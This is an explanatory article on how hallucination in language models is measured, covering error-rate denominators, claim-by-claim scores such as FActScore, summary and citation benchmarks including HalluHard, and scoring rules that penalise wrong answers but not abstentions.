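# Hallucination scores and stratified evaluation of language models

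## What a hallucination score counts

A hallucination score is a number meant to summarise how often, or how badly, a language model hallucinates. Language models are the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a hallucination, in the broad sense, is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Most scores come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. A grader, who may be a person or another language model, compares each reply with the reference answer. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores.

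### One question and its outcomes

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, illustrates its grades with a question about the higher heating value of coal coke, a fuel made from coal. The value is roughly the heat the fuel gives off when burnt, and the answer must be in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A model that replies that it cannot be certain without checking a source has abstained, or declined to answer.

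A model might also reply "probably 28.0, though I am not sure". The figure is wrong, but the reader has a warning, and benchmarks differ on how to grade such a reply. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions whose answers are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their grader counts a hedged falsehood as incorrect. In one of their examples, a model says it does not know the names of Barack Obama's children, then states that he has three. Jackson and colleagues tell their grader to count a rather similar reply as not attempted. Asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, a model says it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reference answer is Ginet alone.

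Even with one set of instructions, the lines between grades are unclear. For *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a model grade each reply ten times with its randomness turned up. They then read the replies on which its grades disagreed most. These included soft refusals and near misses, such as a reply that an astronomer could classify 180 stars an hour when the reference answer was 200.

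### Three error figures from the same replies

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 30, with no partly correct answers. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it answered correctly, is 50%. Its error rate depends on what the number of wrong answers is divided by.

| Figure | Calculation | Result | What a user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per question asked | 20 / 100 | 20% | How often a question of this kind brings back a false answer |
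| Answered-error rate | 20 / (50 + 20) | 29% | How likely an answer is to be wrong, once the model has given one |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 20 / (20 + 30) | 40% | How often the model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly |

The 29% is useful to someone who has an answer from the model and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. The 20% is useful to an organisation that plans to ask thousands of similar questions and wants to estimate how many false answers it will get. The 40% describes the model's behaviour on the questions it did not get right, and Jackson and colleagues call this the hallucination rate. They calculate it as i / (p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct answers and a the number of abstentions. Because the formula leaves out correct answers, a model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions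 has an Omniscience hallucination rate of 80%, although it answers only 8 questions in 100 incorrectly.

Published results show how far the figures can differ. Wei and colleagues list the share of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions for each model they tested. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them), sorts replies similarly, by whether they match the description of the thing asked about. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from those shares.

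| Model and benchmark | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong / all questions | Wrong / answers given | Wrong / not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, SimpleQA | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | 61% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *KGHaluBench* | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 30% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B, *KGHaluBench* | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 59% | 60% | 96% |

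Claude 3 Haiku looks far safer than GPT-4o on two of the three figures and worse on the third, and both rankings are correct. Haiku rarely answered, so it rarely misled anyone, but nearly four in five of the answers it did give were wrong.

The two smaller models make a cleaner comparison because they were right equally often and differed in how they handled the other questions. But abstaining also makes a model less useful. GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions on the same benchmark. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0% on two of the figures but be useless, and its answered-error rate would be undefined (zero divided by zero). Abstention rates also vary widely among one company's models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports rates on SimpleQA of 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 1% for the older o4-mini.

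A low Omniscience hallucination rate does not show that a model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Wei and colleagues measured calibration by asking models to attach a percentage to each answer. A well-calibrated model is right on three quarters of the answers it rates at 75%, but the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence. An error rate is a much weaker test of calibration. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right, so that its Omniscience rate is 100%. If it instead abstains on a random half of the questions, it ends on average with 25 right, 25 wrong and 50 abstentions. Its rate falls to 25 / 75, or 33%, even though the abstentions are unrelated to which answers are wrong. Its answered-error rate stays at 50%.

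Some readers confuse the denominators. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explained the Omniscience rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% rate. Under that definition the two numbers cannot both be true, because they add up to more than 100%. They are consistent if the rate is calculated with the proper denominator, which is the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Incorrect answers are then 88% of that 46%, or about 40% of all questions, which leaves about 6% for abstentions and partly correct answers.

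A leaderboard can avoid the confusion by reporting each measure separately, though different models may then lead on different measures. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of the benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, which adds points for correct answers and subtracts points for wrong ones.

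### False by what standard

People don't agree on which statements are hallucinations, and all of this arithmetic depends on that classification. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports in its literature review that Maleki and colleagues looked for definitions in fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage.

The main division is between factuality, a statement's agreement with the world, and faithfulness, its agreement with a source text given to the model. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes the pair as absolute correctness and adherence to the input. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that is true but unfaithful. A model reads a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives,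 it replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering would probably accept it as true. Conversely, a summary that repeats an error in its source is faithful but false.

Faithfulness is the older standard. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Work on summarization then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source can neither confirm nor refute. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates the extrinsic kind with a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that the manuscript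 was finished in 1797. The date may well be right, but the reference text does not mention it. A strict faithfulness score counts the addition as an error, while a factuality score does so only if the date is wrong. As models began to answer without a source text, the term came to cover any fluent statement that is false about the world.

A stricter definition also requires the model to sound confident. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. Only 35% of the hallucination papers it audited do the same. Under this definition, "probably 28.0, though I am not sure" is an expression of uncertainty, not a hallucination, whereas SimpleQA's grader would mark it incorrect.

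Liu and colleagues try to bring the definitions under one scheme. Every evaluation, they argue, assumes a reference world W (a document, a database or the facts at large) and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. Together these assign each claim c in a reply to the input x one of three values, true, false or unknown. The reply hallucinates if at least one of its claims comes out false:

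T(x, c) = false for some claim c in the reply, given W and P.

In the Holmes case, the summary researcher uses the passage as W and the other researcher uses the real world. The scheme is useful because it requires benchmark designers to state that choice. However, it doesn't fully preserve every older usage. It classes a claim that nobody can check as unknown, and Liu and colleagues do not want such claims automatically treated as hallucinations, so many extrinsic cases are no longer counted.

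At the other extreme, Cossio reports a definition from the theory of computation under which a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the single correct one on at least one input. An abstention would also count as a difference. This definition supports a proof that every computable model hallucinates, but because one failure is enough, a model that errs once in a million questions and one that errs on half of them both count as hallucinating.

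A hallucination score also depends on how much text receives one verdict. In *HalluScore*, a later benchmark of 827 Arabic questions, Alansari and Luqman (2026) had people check the replies already classed as non-hallucinated for "partial hallucination", where a reply answers the main question properly but adds invented facts. A score with one verdict per reply would have passed all such replies. This hardly matters for a one-line answer, but a page of biography may contain thirty claims, two of them false, and calling the whole page right or wrong loses most of that information.

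### Why a single average can mislead

Suppose that half of the 100 questions in the earlier example were about history and half about medicine. In history the model gets 45 right and 1 wrong, and abstains on 4. In medicine it gets 5 right and 19 wrong, and abstains on 26. The totals and the overall answered-error rate of 29% are the same as before, but the rate is 2% in history and 79% in medicine, so the average describes neither subject. Overall scores also depend on the mix of questions. If 20 questions were about history and 80 about medicine, the same model would get about 31% of all questions wrong instead of 20%.

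A stratified evaluation reports each group of questions, or stratum, separately. Jackson and colleagues did this for six broad domains and found that different models led in different domains. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 in business; and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics, so a laboratory choosing by overall rank could have missed a model that suited it.

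Each stratum needs enough questions for its score to be informative. Jackson and colleagues have publicly released a tenth of their benchmark, 600 questions across 42 topics, or about 14 per topic. They consider this public set large enough for an overall result but too small for results by domain or topic.

Researchers have taken five main approaches to these problems. For long replies, some split the text into claims and count the unsupported ones. Others keep one verdict per question but subtract marks for wrong answers and not for abstentions, so that guessing is no longer an advantage. A third approach compares a model's accuracy with its own rating of the questions' difficulty. Stratified tests divide the results by subject and by cognitive level, from recalling a fact to evaluating an argument or creating something new. Kim and colleagues instead divide errors by whether the model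 can correctly answer a reworded version of the question.

Two disputes concern all five approaches. The first is whether a score remains stable when the grader or the questions change. The second is whether a good score shows that a model is truthful, since a model can be accurate without being honest.

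## Counting unsupported claims in what a model writes

Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness, a legal dispute or a historical figure usually gets back paragraphs containing dozens of statements. Tests made of one-line questions don't cover such answers. The case for claim-by-claim scoring is that an evaluation should check each statement in the kind of text people read.

The best evidence for this view is how errors are spread through long text. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), from which most later claim-by-claim scores derive, found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information each, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. In the paper's opening example, a source supports two thirds of the facts in one biography and a tenth of those in another, yet an all-or-nothing rule gives both a zero. All three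 systems tested also made more errors towards the end of a text than at the beginning, a pattern that a one-line answer is too short to show.

Models may also be more cautious with short questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long conversations, includes a side experiment with 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. The models declined to answer these questions much more often than they declined in their long replies. A model that abstains on short questions may therefore still make things up in long replies.

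### From a paragraph to a percentage

To score a text, a grader splits it into claims, looks for evidence on each, marks each one as supported or unsupported, and divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims. A claim, which Min and colleagues call an atomic fact, is a short statement that carries one piece of information.

Suppose a model writes this biography of an invented botanist:

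> Elena Marsh was a Welsh botanist, born in Cardiff in 1902. She studied in Bristol, described three new species of moss and won the Harcourt Medal. In later life she taught evening classes and kept bees. She died in 1971.

The grader compares it with an encyclopedia page, also invented, that gives her year of birth as 1904 and doesn't mention the classes or the bees.

| Claim | What the page has | Verdict |
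|---|---|---|
| She was Welsh | The same | Supported |
| She was a botanist | The same | Supported |
| She was born in Cardiff | The same | Supported |
| She was born in 1902 | 1904 | Unsupported |
| She studied in Bristol | The same | Supported |
| She described three new species of moss | The same | Supported |
| She won the Harcourt Medal | The same | Supported |
| She taught evening classes | Nothing | Unsupported |
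| She kept bees | Nothing | Unsupported |
| She died in 1971 | The same | Supported |

The page supports seven of the ten claims, so the biography scores 70%. In symbols, for a reply y, its list of claims A(y) and a reference source C:

f(y) = (number of claims in A(y) that C supports) / (number of claims in A(y)).

This fraction is the reply's factual precision. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered, so it excludes abstentions, as the answered-error rate does. Every reply has the same weight, whatever its length. If the model's next biography contains only two claims, both supported, its score rises to 85%, the average of 70% and 100%, although 3 of the 12 claims it has made are unsupported.

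Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they meet these conditions fairly well. The second assumption is the most artificial. In the example, the wrong year of birth lowers the score exactly as much as the claim about bees, and a wrong dose in a medical answer would count no more than either. The score also depends a little on how the grader divides the text into claims. If it splits the moss claim in two (she described new species of moss; there were three of them), the same biography scores 8 out of 11, or 73%.

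Finding the evidence is harder when no single page covers the subject. Many researchers use SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a grading program released with LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a language model writes a Google query for each claim and reads the results, repeating this five times before it rates the claim. They object that the program gets only the snippets on the results page. If the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the linked page, SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported.

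### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues began with human graders. They picked 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure, and asked three systems for a biography of each: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which could search the web. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and one group of freelancers corrected it. A second group checked the claims against the English Wikipedia and labelled each one supported, not supported or irrelevant.

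The table gives the average shares they published. The last column is a calculation from those shares, and it leaves out the irrelevant claims.

| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | FActScore | Without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85% |

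The published scores match the shares only if irrelevant claims count as failures. PerplexityAI scored 71.5%, even though it could have copied the right Wikipedia page, and more than half of the shortfall comes from material that had nothing to do with the person, often pasted from its search results. With the other two systems, most irrelevant claims built on an earlier unsupported claim, so there is a better case for counting them as failures.

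A claim marked "not supported" is not necessarily false. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Thirteen each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence. Another 7 were claims Wikipedia should have mentioned if true but did not, such as a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. Of the rest, 5 were matters of opinion, 3 were annotators' mistakes, 1 was irrelevant, and 1 concerned a film on which Wikipedia was inconsistent. Strictly speaking, the score therefore measures agreement with Wikipedia, which serves as a stand-in for factuality.

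ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's score also fell by about half, even though it could look people up. PerplexityAI's citations didn't help readers tell supported sentences from unsupported ones, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had a citation.

Checking one biography by hand cost $4. To test more models, Min and colleagues automated the work, using one language model to split the text into claims and another to judge each claim against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The best version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, although it was less reliable on individual claims. They used it on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the two stages and the three assumptions.

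### Summaries checked against their documents

Finding evidence is much simpler when the user supplies the document. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that asks each model to summarize an article in no more than a fifth of the article's length, using only that text and making no inferences. Vectara's hallucination detection model, HHEM, then compares the summary with the article and returns a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination.

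The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below that threshold. It measures faithfulness with one verdict per summary, so a summary with one unsupported detail may count the same as one made up entirely. A rate of 10% means that HHEM scored one summary in ten below the threshold, not that one statement in ten was unsupported. Vectara excludes refusals to summarise an article from the rate, and reports the answer rate and average summary length beside it.

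The first dataset had 1,000 articles, and the leading models' scores on it had bunched together. Its replacement has 7,731, divided almost evenly between simple texts, such as news stories, and complex ones, such as pages from a processor's technical manual. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text) and cover ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara does not publish the articles, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test.

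When the new dataset launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. A model's general ability is evidently a poor guide to how closely it keeps to a text. Rates were generally higher than on the old articles, and long or complex articles produced more hallucinations than short or simple ones. Vectara sells HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem it measures.

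*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), by Google's researchers, sets a broader task. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that the model can only meet with a long answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes the second version of the test, says that people outside the company wrote the prompts, which ask for summaries, rewritten documents and answers to questions. The writers were told to avoid anything that required creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or inferring the author's intentions. These exclusions keep reasoning errors out of the score, but they also make the test easier than much professional work.

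Grading has two phases. Several judge models first check whether the reply fulfils the request, and disqualify it if it does not. They then check whether the document supports the whole reply. The final score combines their verdicts, because a single judge might be biased. According to a review article, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the set has 1,719 examples, 859 of them private, and Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early results with 83.6%. The second version keeps the prompts but uses new judges, so its lower scores do not mean that models have got worse. A table in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists GPT-5 at 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 62.1%.

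### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues wanted a test that would stay difficult for a model with web search. GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly, which is near the ceiling because about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers may be wrong. Long answers on well-documented topics had also become easy, with the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on LongFact down to around 1% even without search.

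The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Half of those papers had more than 1,000 citations, and half had between 5 and 30. The model wrote the medical questions from published clinical guidelines. The coding questions cover four programming languages. Experts reviewed all the questions.

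Each conversation has three turns. The model answers an opening question and then two follow-ups from a second model that plays the user. Outside coding, every question comes with an instruction to cite a source in the text for each factual claim. Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement without support in either the model's training data or the documents it was given. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so the citations give the grader something to check instead.

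The grader picks out claims that come with a citation and searches the web for the source, in up to five rounds. It stops early if it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, it opens the web pages and PDF files and selects the most relevant passages from the full text. It then makes two separate checks:

- Reference: does the source exist, and are the details of the citation right?
- Content: does the source support what the model attributes to it?

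A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", which cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The claim passes the first check because the paper exists, but it fails the second because SimpleQA's designers required answers that do not change over time.

Code seldom comes with citations, so a grader checking code reads the whole reply and looks for invented packages, imports and functions. One is enough to fail the reply. For example, a reply fails if it calls *read_jsonl* from pandas, a common data-handling library that has no such function.

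To save money, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three citation-based fields and drew five claims at random from each reply. That gives at most 1,500 claims per model and field. In coding they used all 200 questions, for 600 replies. The models dated from August to December 2025. These are the hallucination rates of the two that they also tested with web search:

| Field | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, web search |
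|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine, and its rate in coding rose slightly. For GPT-5.2-thinking, by contrast, web search halved the rate in coding and raised it slightly in law.

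The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Opus 4.5 with search hallucinated "in about 30 percent of cases". That figure is an average of four fields, weighted equally. A case is a single claim in three of the fields and a whole reply in the fourth. Under the instructions for legal cases, which Fan and colleagues describe as similar to the others, the grader fails a claim that the source supports only in part, or a true claim whose citation has the wrong page number. The figure is therefore best read as the share of cited claims that a strict checker would reject, rather than the share that were false.

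The two checks help explain the effect of web search. On the research questions, Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% with search, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and its content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%. The two kinds of failure overlap heavily, because a claim whose source does not exist generally fails the content check too. Subtracting the reference failures from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

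| Model, research questions | All hallucinated claims | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved how often Opus 4.5 cited a real source that did not support its claim, but it hardly changed this for GPT-5.2-thinking, which still made this error in almost half of its claims. A reader would find this error harder to catch than a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

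Fan and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.5 leads partly because it cites sources that are easier for the models to read. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. GPT-5.2-thinking tended to cite research papers, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources. If Fan and colleagues are right, a user who needs the primary literature might not benefit from that part of Opus 4.5's lead.

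Without search, larger and newer models did better. The average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Letting a model reason before it answers helped the GPT models but not DeepSeek's, whose reasoning version had a rate of 76.8%, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary version.

Rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since they generate each reply from the whole conversation so far. Some of the bad references from the first turn came back later, but for five of the seven models they checked, fewer than one in ten did, so direct copying can explain only part of the rise. In coding, the rate fell from turn to turn, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

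### Longer answers, evasive answers and false sources

The most common objection to these scores is that a longer answer contains more claims to get wrong. How much this matters depends on the unit that receives the verdict. If a grader fails a whole reply for a single unsupported claim, length has a large effect. Suppose that each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that a reply with n claims fails is then

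1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 10 claims and 26% for 30. The second model is no less careful than the first, but it looks more than twice as bad. FACTS Grounding and the coding part of HalluHard both use such a rule. Vectara's rate is open to the same effect, since a longer summary gives HHEM more to find fault with. Its limit on length stops models from writing at will, but because the limit is a fifth of the article, long articles still allow longer summaries. That may be part of the reason why they produce more hallucinations.

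The percentage of unsupported claims rises with length only if the additional claims are more often unsupported than the first ones, as Min and colleagues found them to be. But a percentage also hides how many claims the text makes. They estimated that around 40% of claims were supported for each of two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B. Alpaca's biographies had about 17 claims each, roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported, while Vicuna's had about 46, roughly 18 supported and 28 unsupported. Some readers would prefer Vicuna's biographies for the extra information and others would avoid them for the extra errors, but the percentage shows neither difference.

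Fan and colleagues draw the same number of claims from every reply, so long replies carry no more weight than short ones. They still suspect that longer replies have higher hallucination rates, because models that reason for longer write more detailed answers with more citations. Their figures are mixed. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort cited the most sources (920) and had its lowest hallucination rate (25.7%). At medium effort, it cited 882 sources and had a rate of 33.5%.

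A more serious weakness is that evasion can raise the score. If the model in the earlier example had written only "Elena Marsh was a Welsh botanist", it would have scored 100% instead of 70%. A model that abstains on every difficult name will probably also get a higher FActScore. Min and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims next to the score. Vectara limited its chart of the top 25 models to those that had summarised at least 95% of the articles. The first phase of grading in FACTS Grounding disqualifies replies that avoid the request.

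HalluHard's grader extracts only claims that have a citation, so it misses false statements that have none. A model that ignored the instruction and cited only the sources it was most likely to get right could therefore lower its measured hallucination rate. Drawing five claims from each reply does not prevent this.

A more direct remedy is to add recall, which is the share of the facts a good answer ought to include that the model did include. Suppose that the page on Elena Marsh has 14 facts worth telling. The full biography covers 7 of them, so its recall is 50%. The one-sentence version covers 2, or 14%. A common way to combine the two measures is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

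F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The full biography then scores 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.2, or 58%, while the evasive one-sentence version scores 25% and no longer ranks first.

Measuring recall is difficult because someone has to decide which 14 facts belong on the list. Min and colleagues left recall for later work, but one of their examples shows why counting facts is not enough. A biography of Mary I of England gets its facts right and mentions that she lost her place in the line of succession, but never explains how she regained it and became queen. Adding minor facts would not fix that omission. The right length also depends on the user, since fourteen facts would not suit someone who asked for one sentence about Elena Marsh.

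Measuring recall doesn't correct for errors in the source itself. If Elena Marsh was really born in 1902, the encyclopedia page is wrong and the model is right, but the score still counts the model's claim as unsupported. Vectara's instructions forbid a model to use information from outside the article, even to correct a mistake in it. That rule suits someone asking what a contract says, but not someone asking when Elena Marsh was born. HalluHard's two checks have the same problem, since a claim taken accurately from a mistaken paper passes both.

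## Penalising wrong answers but not abstentions

A model can raise its FActScore by declining to write about obscure people, but most tests with one answer per question encourage guessing. They are usually scored by accuracy, which gives no credit for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Several researchers therefore want tests to subtract marks for wrong answers and leave abstentions at zero.

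### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The best-known argument for this change is in OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025). If a model has no information about a stranger's birthday, a guessed date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

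If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and an abstention earns 0. Any answer with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is also true for a model with web search, since guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. One signals when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while the other always guesses and so scores higher on accuracy. OpenAI gives an example using two of its own models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini almost never abstained, and got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times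 as many wrong answers.

Scoring doesn't explain why models produce falsehoods in the first place. Kalai and colleagues trace these to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. They show that errors would arise even if that text contained none. Their proof compares writing valid statements with the easier job of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can do the easier job: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the test is an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, then, roughly,

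share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misclassifies.

The full version subtracts two terms, which are small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones and the model is well calibrated. A model can learn to classify spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

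This result applies only to models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a simple program with a database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to every question it couldn't answer with them. Later training could in principle teach a language model to abstain in the same way, but often does not, which they blame on how models are scored. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains hallucinations. They conclude that another specialised hallucination test would achieve little while developers compete on the other benchmarks, and that those benchmarks need new scoring rules.

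When wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, guessing can raise a model's expected score but never lower it. The claim that this scoring makes hallucinations persist is less certain, because the paper supports it with reasoning and a small survey, not an experiment showing that new scoring rules change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's example also suggests that the incentive can be resisted, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards.

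### How confident a model should be before it answers

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points if it gives that answer. This is more than 0 when p(1 + k) is greater than k, so answering pays only when

p > k / (1 + k).

| Penalty k | Answering pays above | Expected points at 60% confidence | Expected points at 80% confidence |
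|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Plain accuracy sets the penalty k to 0. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a penalty of one third of a point gives guessing an average score of zero. Human exams have long used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

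Kalai and colleagues derive the penalty for a wrong answer from the confidence threshold, t, as t / (1 − t). They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

The rule works as intended only if the model can estimate how likely its answers are to be right, so the penalty lowers scores for overconfidence as well as ignorance. For example, a model that is 80% confident in its answers but right only 60% of the time will keep answering under a penalty of 3, and will lose 0.6 points per question on average.

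Kalai and colleagues also want each question to include the threshold and the penalty. Their sample instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and gives the penalty for a mistake. Without this information, the model can't tell how cautious to be. A model that answers when it is 60% sure will do well under a penalty of 1 and badly under a penalty of 3, so a model that isn't told the penalty can't be best under both unless it is always right. A model given the threshold can adjust when it answers. Testers could then run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether its errors fall as they should when the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration. It requires the model to act on its confidence, but not to state it as a percentage.

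### SimpleQA and the F-score

Wei and colleagues had recorded abstentions separately a year earlier, in SimpleQA. They wanted a model that answers as many questions as it can and abstains when it isn't confident. Measuring this requires questions with indisputable answers. Each question could have only one answer, so "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" was changed to ask for either the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time and be something a model could have known by the end of 2023.

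The writer of each question supplied a web page as evidence, and a second person answered the question independently. Wei and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two agreed. To make the test hard, they showed the writers replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and allowed a question only if at least one reply was wrong. SimpleQA therefore measures error rates on difficult questions, and ordinary users would probably see fewer mistakes.

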